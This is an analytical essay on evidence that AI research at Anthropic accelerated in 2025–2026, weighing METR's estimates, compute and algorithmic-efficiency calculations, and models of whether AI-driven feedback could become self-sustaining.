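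Anthropic's later system cards reported higher speed-ups. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the September estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 as at least 1.5 times and the estimate for Haiku 5.5 as about 1.7 times. The Haiku estimate is below two, but the Opus estimate is a lower bound and doesn't rule out a speed-up of two or more.

In a November 2026 assessment, METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Nearly all of that baseline period falls after the April 2024 acceleration, so this would be a second acceleration.

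METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. As thezvi acknowledges, one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Including internal models is reasonable, since they are what the company can build, but analysts must then date all models the same way. Suppose progress is steady at 15 points a year, and they date last year's model by its release but this year's by the end of its training, three months before release. Fifteen points would then seem to have taken nine months, and the rate would look a third higher than it is.

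METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By this calculation, AI alone would double the pace only if the total speed-up were 2.25 times, which is within METR's range but above its central estimate. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks, based on the report and the policy, that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already. Part of the difficulty may be the starting point, because AI was already helping somewhat in 2025. Its total effect would be larger if today's pace were compared with that of a company without AI.

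METR's financial independence makes its judgement more credible. It relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although the companies give it free use of their models. But Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80% figure. Globaia reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions on it. In November Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic's own analysis would cover where the company stands relative to its policy.

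### Computing power, methods, staff and AI labour

The break in 2024 shows that progress can speed up a lot without much help from AI. Anthropic didn't release Claude Code until February 2025, and AI tools still slowed experienced developers down in METR's trial that spring. The more likely cause is the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. The estimated break came several months before the first of these models, but the estimate is based on few records and could easily be off by that much.

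Growth in computing power or staff doesn't by itself explain an acceleration. A company that triples its staff every year can sustain steady progress, but progress speeds up only if staff numbers start growing faster or the extra people become more useful.

One can estimate how much faster computing power would have to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the main inputs. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Across models, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more index points, so growth of 4.5 times a year adds about 10 points a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, they add about 7 more. The total of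 17 points a year is close to the observed 14 or 15.

Companies would have to increase training compute about 34-fold a year to reach 30 points a year through compute alone. This calculation supports METR's confident view that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

A single jump requires much less extra compute than a sustained speedup. Mythos Preview gained about eight points in two months, compared with 2.6 on the old trend. Training it with 2.3 times as much compute as the trend implied would explain the difference. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had used about 10^27 operations, which is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend but could have been above Anthropic's own trend.

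The timing makes AI labour a much better explanation for a speed-up in 2026 than for one in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1% at the start of the year. Agents' automation ratings at Anthropic rose over the same months. But new training methods could also have arrived in 2026, and heavy use of agents would accompany faster progress even if it caused only part of it.

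METR's 80% can be consistent with Anthropic's claim that people were responsible for the advances in Mythos Preview, because METR's figure is for the pace in October and METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time. People could have produced the first part of the acceleration, with AI doing most to sustain it since.

### What algorithmic efficiency adds

Researchers try to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs by estimating algorithmic efficiency. If this year's model matches last year's with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. If efficiency began growing faster, that would rule out larger training runs as the explanation, but it wouldn't show whether people or AI had found the better methods.

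Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency in two steps. They first compared small and large models that a company had trained with the same methods and data, to see how much capability extra computing power buys. They then calculated how much capability the best models had gained beyond what their computing power could explain, and converted the remainder into savings of compute. If *k* is the gain in capability each time compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and *b* is the yearly gain at fixed compute, efficiency grows each year by a factor of

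e^(*b*/*k*).

They had enough data for three families of models, all from Meta.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | *b* | Yearly growth in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The central estimate is sixfold growth a year, but the range runs from no growth to 50-fold. The range is so wide because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent. If extra computing power adds little capability, better methods must explain nearly all of the gain, and they must have saved an enormous amount of compute.

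Direct comparisons of individual models are even less stable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

Other methods give yearly efficiency gains of 1.5-fold to 10-fold. Some estimates cover only pretraining, and others cover all the methods that go into a model. One study found that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, so there may not be a single rate. Companies have also published little about training compute since 2024. On the logarithmic scale that matters for the index, a tenfold yearly gain is slightly more than twice as fast as a threefold one. The disagreement about the normal rate is therefore as big as the doubling that Anthropic's threshold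 is meant to detect, and efficiency estimates can't yet confirm or rule one out.

### When feedback sustains itself

AI could double the pace of progress once and have no further effect, or each improvement could lead to a bigger one. Cunningham and colleagues work out what separates these cases. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if staff, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

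In their model, more capable AI adds to research effort, research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, and higher efficiency makes the next AI more capable. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of these three effects. Suppose one more index point raises research effort by 15%. On their estimates, efficiency would eventually rise by about 15% too, which would add about one more index point. That point would again raise research effort by 15%, and so on. If each point raised research effort by less than 15%, each round would be smaller than the last, and if it raised effort by more, each round would be bigger.

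To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave Anthropic's engineers no uplift when the older model came out, and used the fourfold uplift that staff reported in 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. Using Redwood's estimate of a 1.55-fold uplift instead, the gain would be less than 3% per point.

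So the feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself, but it could still have a large effect. At 9%, one extra point leads to another 0.6 of a point, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5, so other improvements would eventually count for 2.5 times as much as without the feedback. This estimate is therefore compatible with METR's finding that AI has greatly sped up Anthropic's progress.

The 15% threshold is not very sensitive to the dispute about efficiency. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, each doubling must be worth fewer index points, because the observed progress is the same, and the two changes cancel out. The threshold depends on how many points better methods add each year for a given growth in research effort. The calibration implies about seven, which agrees with Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Their range is roughly 2 to 12 points, which would put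 the threshold between 46% (at 2 points) and 9% (at 12 points). The staff's own estimate of uplift would be just enough to meet a 9% threshold.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent points may be worth more than early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They say that the link from capability to faster research is the most uncertain one, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

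The loop can also weaken. AI may improve some parts of training and not others. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power, cutting one to almost nothing only about doubles overall efficiency, and improving that step further adds very little. Some methods may also work only at large scale, so they have no effect until companies build enough computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for such reasons, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

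They also separate the capabilities that improve AI research from those that matter to the wider economy. Only the first kind has to improve for the loop to run. Models could therefore improve at an accelerating rate at coding and optimisation, but at the old rate at managing a project or judging an argument. Anthropic's index would pick up such an acceleration because it emphasises easily checked tasks. METR gives this as a reason its own estimate might exaggerate the real improvement.

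### The dispute over an explosion

Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion is under way, because he calculates a growing gap between agents' performance on real work and projections from capability indices. If he is right, each additional index point adds less to research than one would expect from the scores, and the feedback loop between AI progress and AI research is weaker too. The gap is a good reason to distrust projections from benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence that research hasn't sped up, because it partly reflects how METR measures task length.

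The opposing case is about the longer term. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

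This is consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who also include Basil Halperin, because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, and at Anthropic in August AI did none of the work autonomously. The disagreement is about how quickly AI will automate the remaining tasks. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

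In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", KSL reports. He has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, which gives his appeal some weight, but it contains no measurement that they could check. Forecasters were more sceptical a year earlier. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, gave it 8%. Both groups answered before the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic.

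Companies could narrow the disagreement with fairly little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little progress, a shortage of chips would soon limit the gains from faster AI labour.
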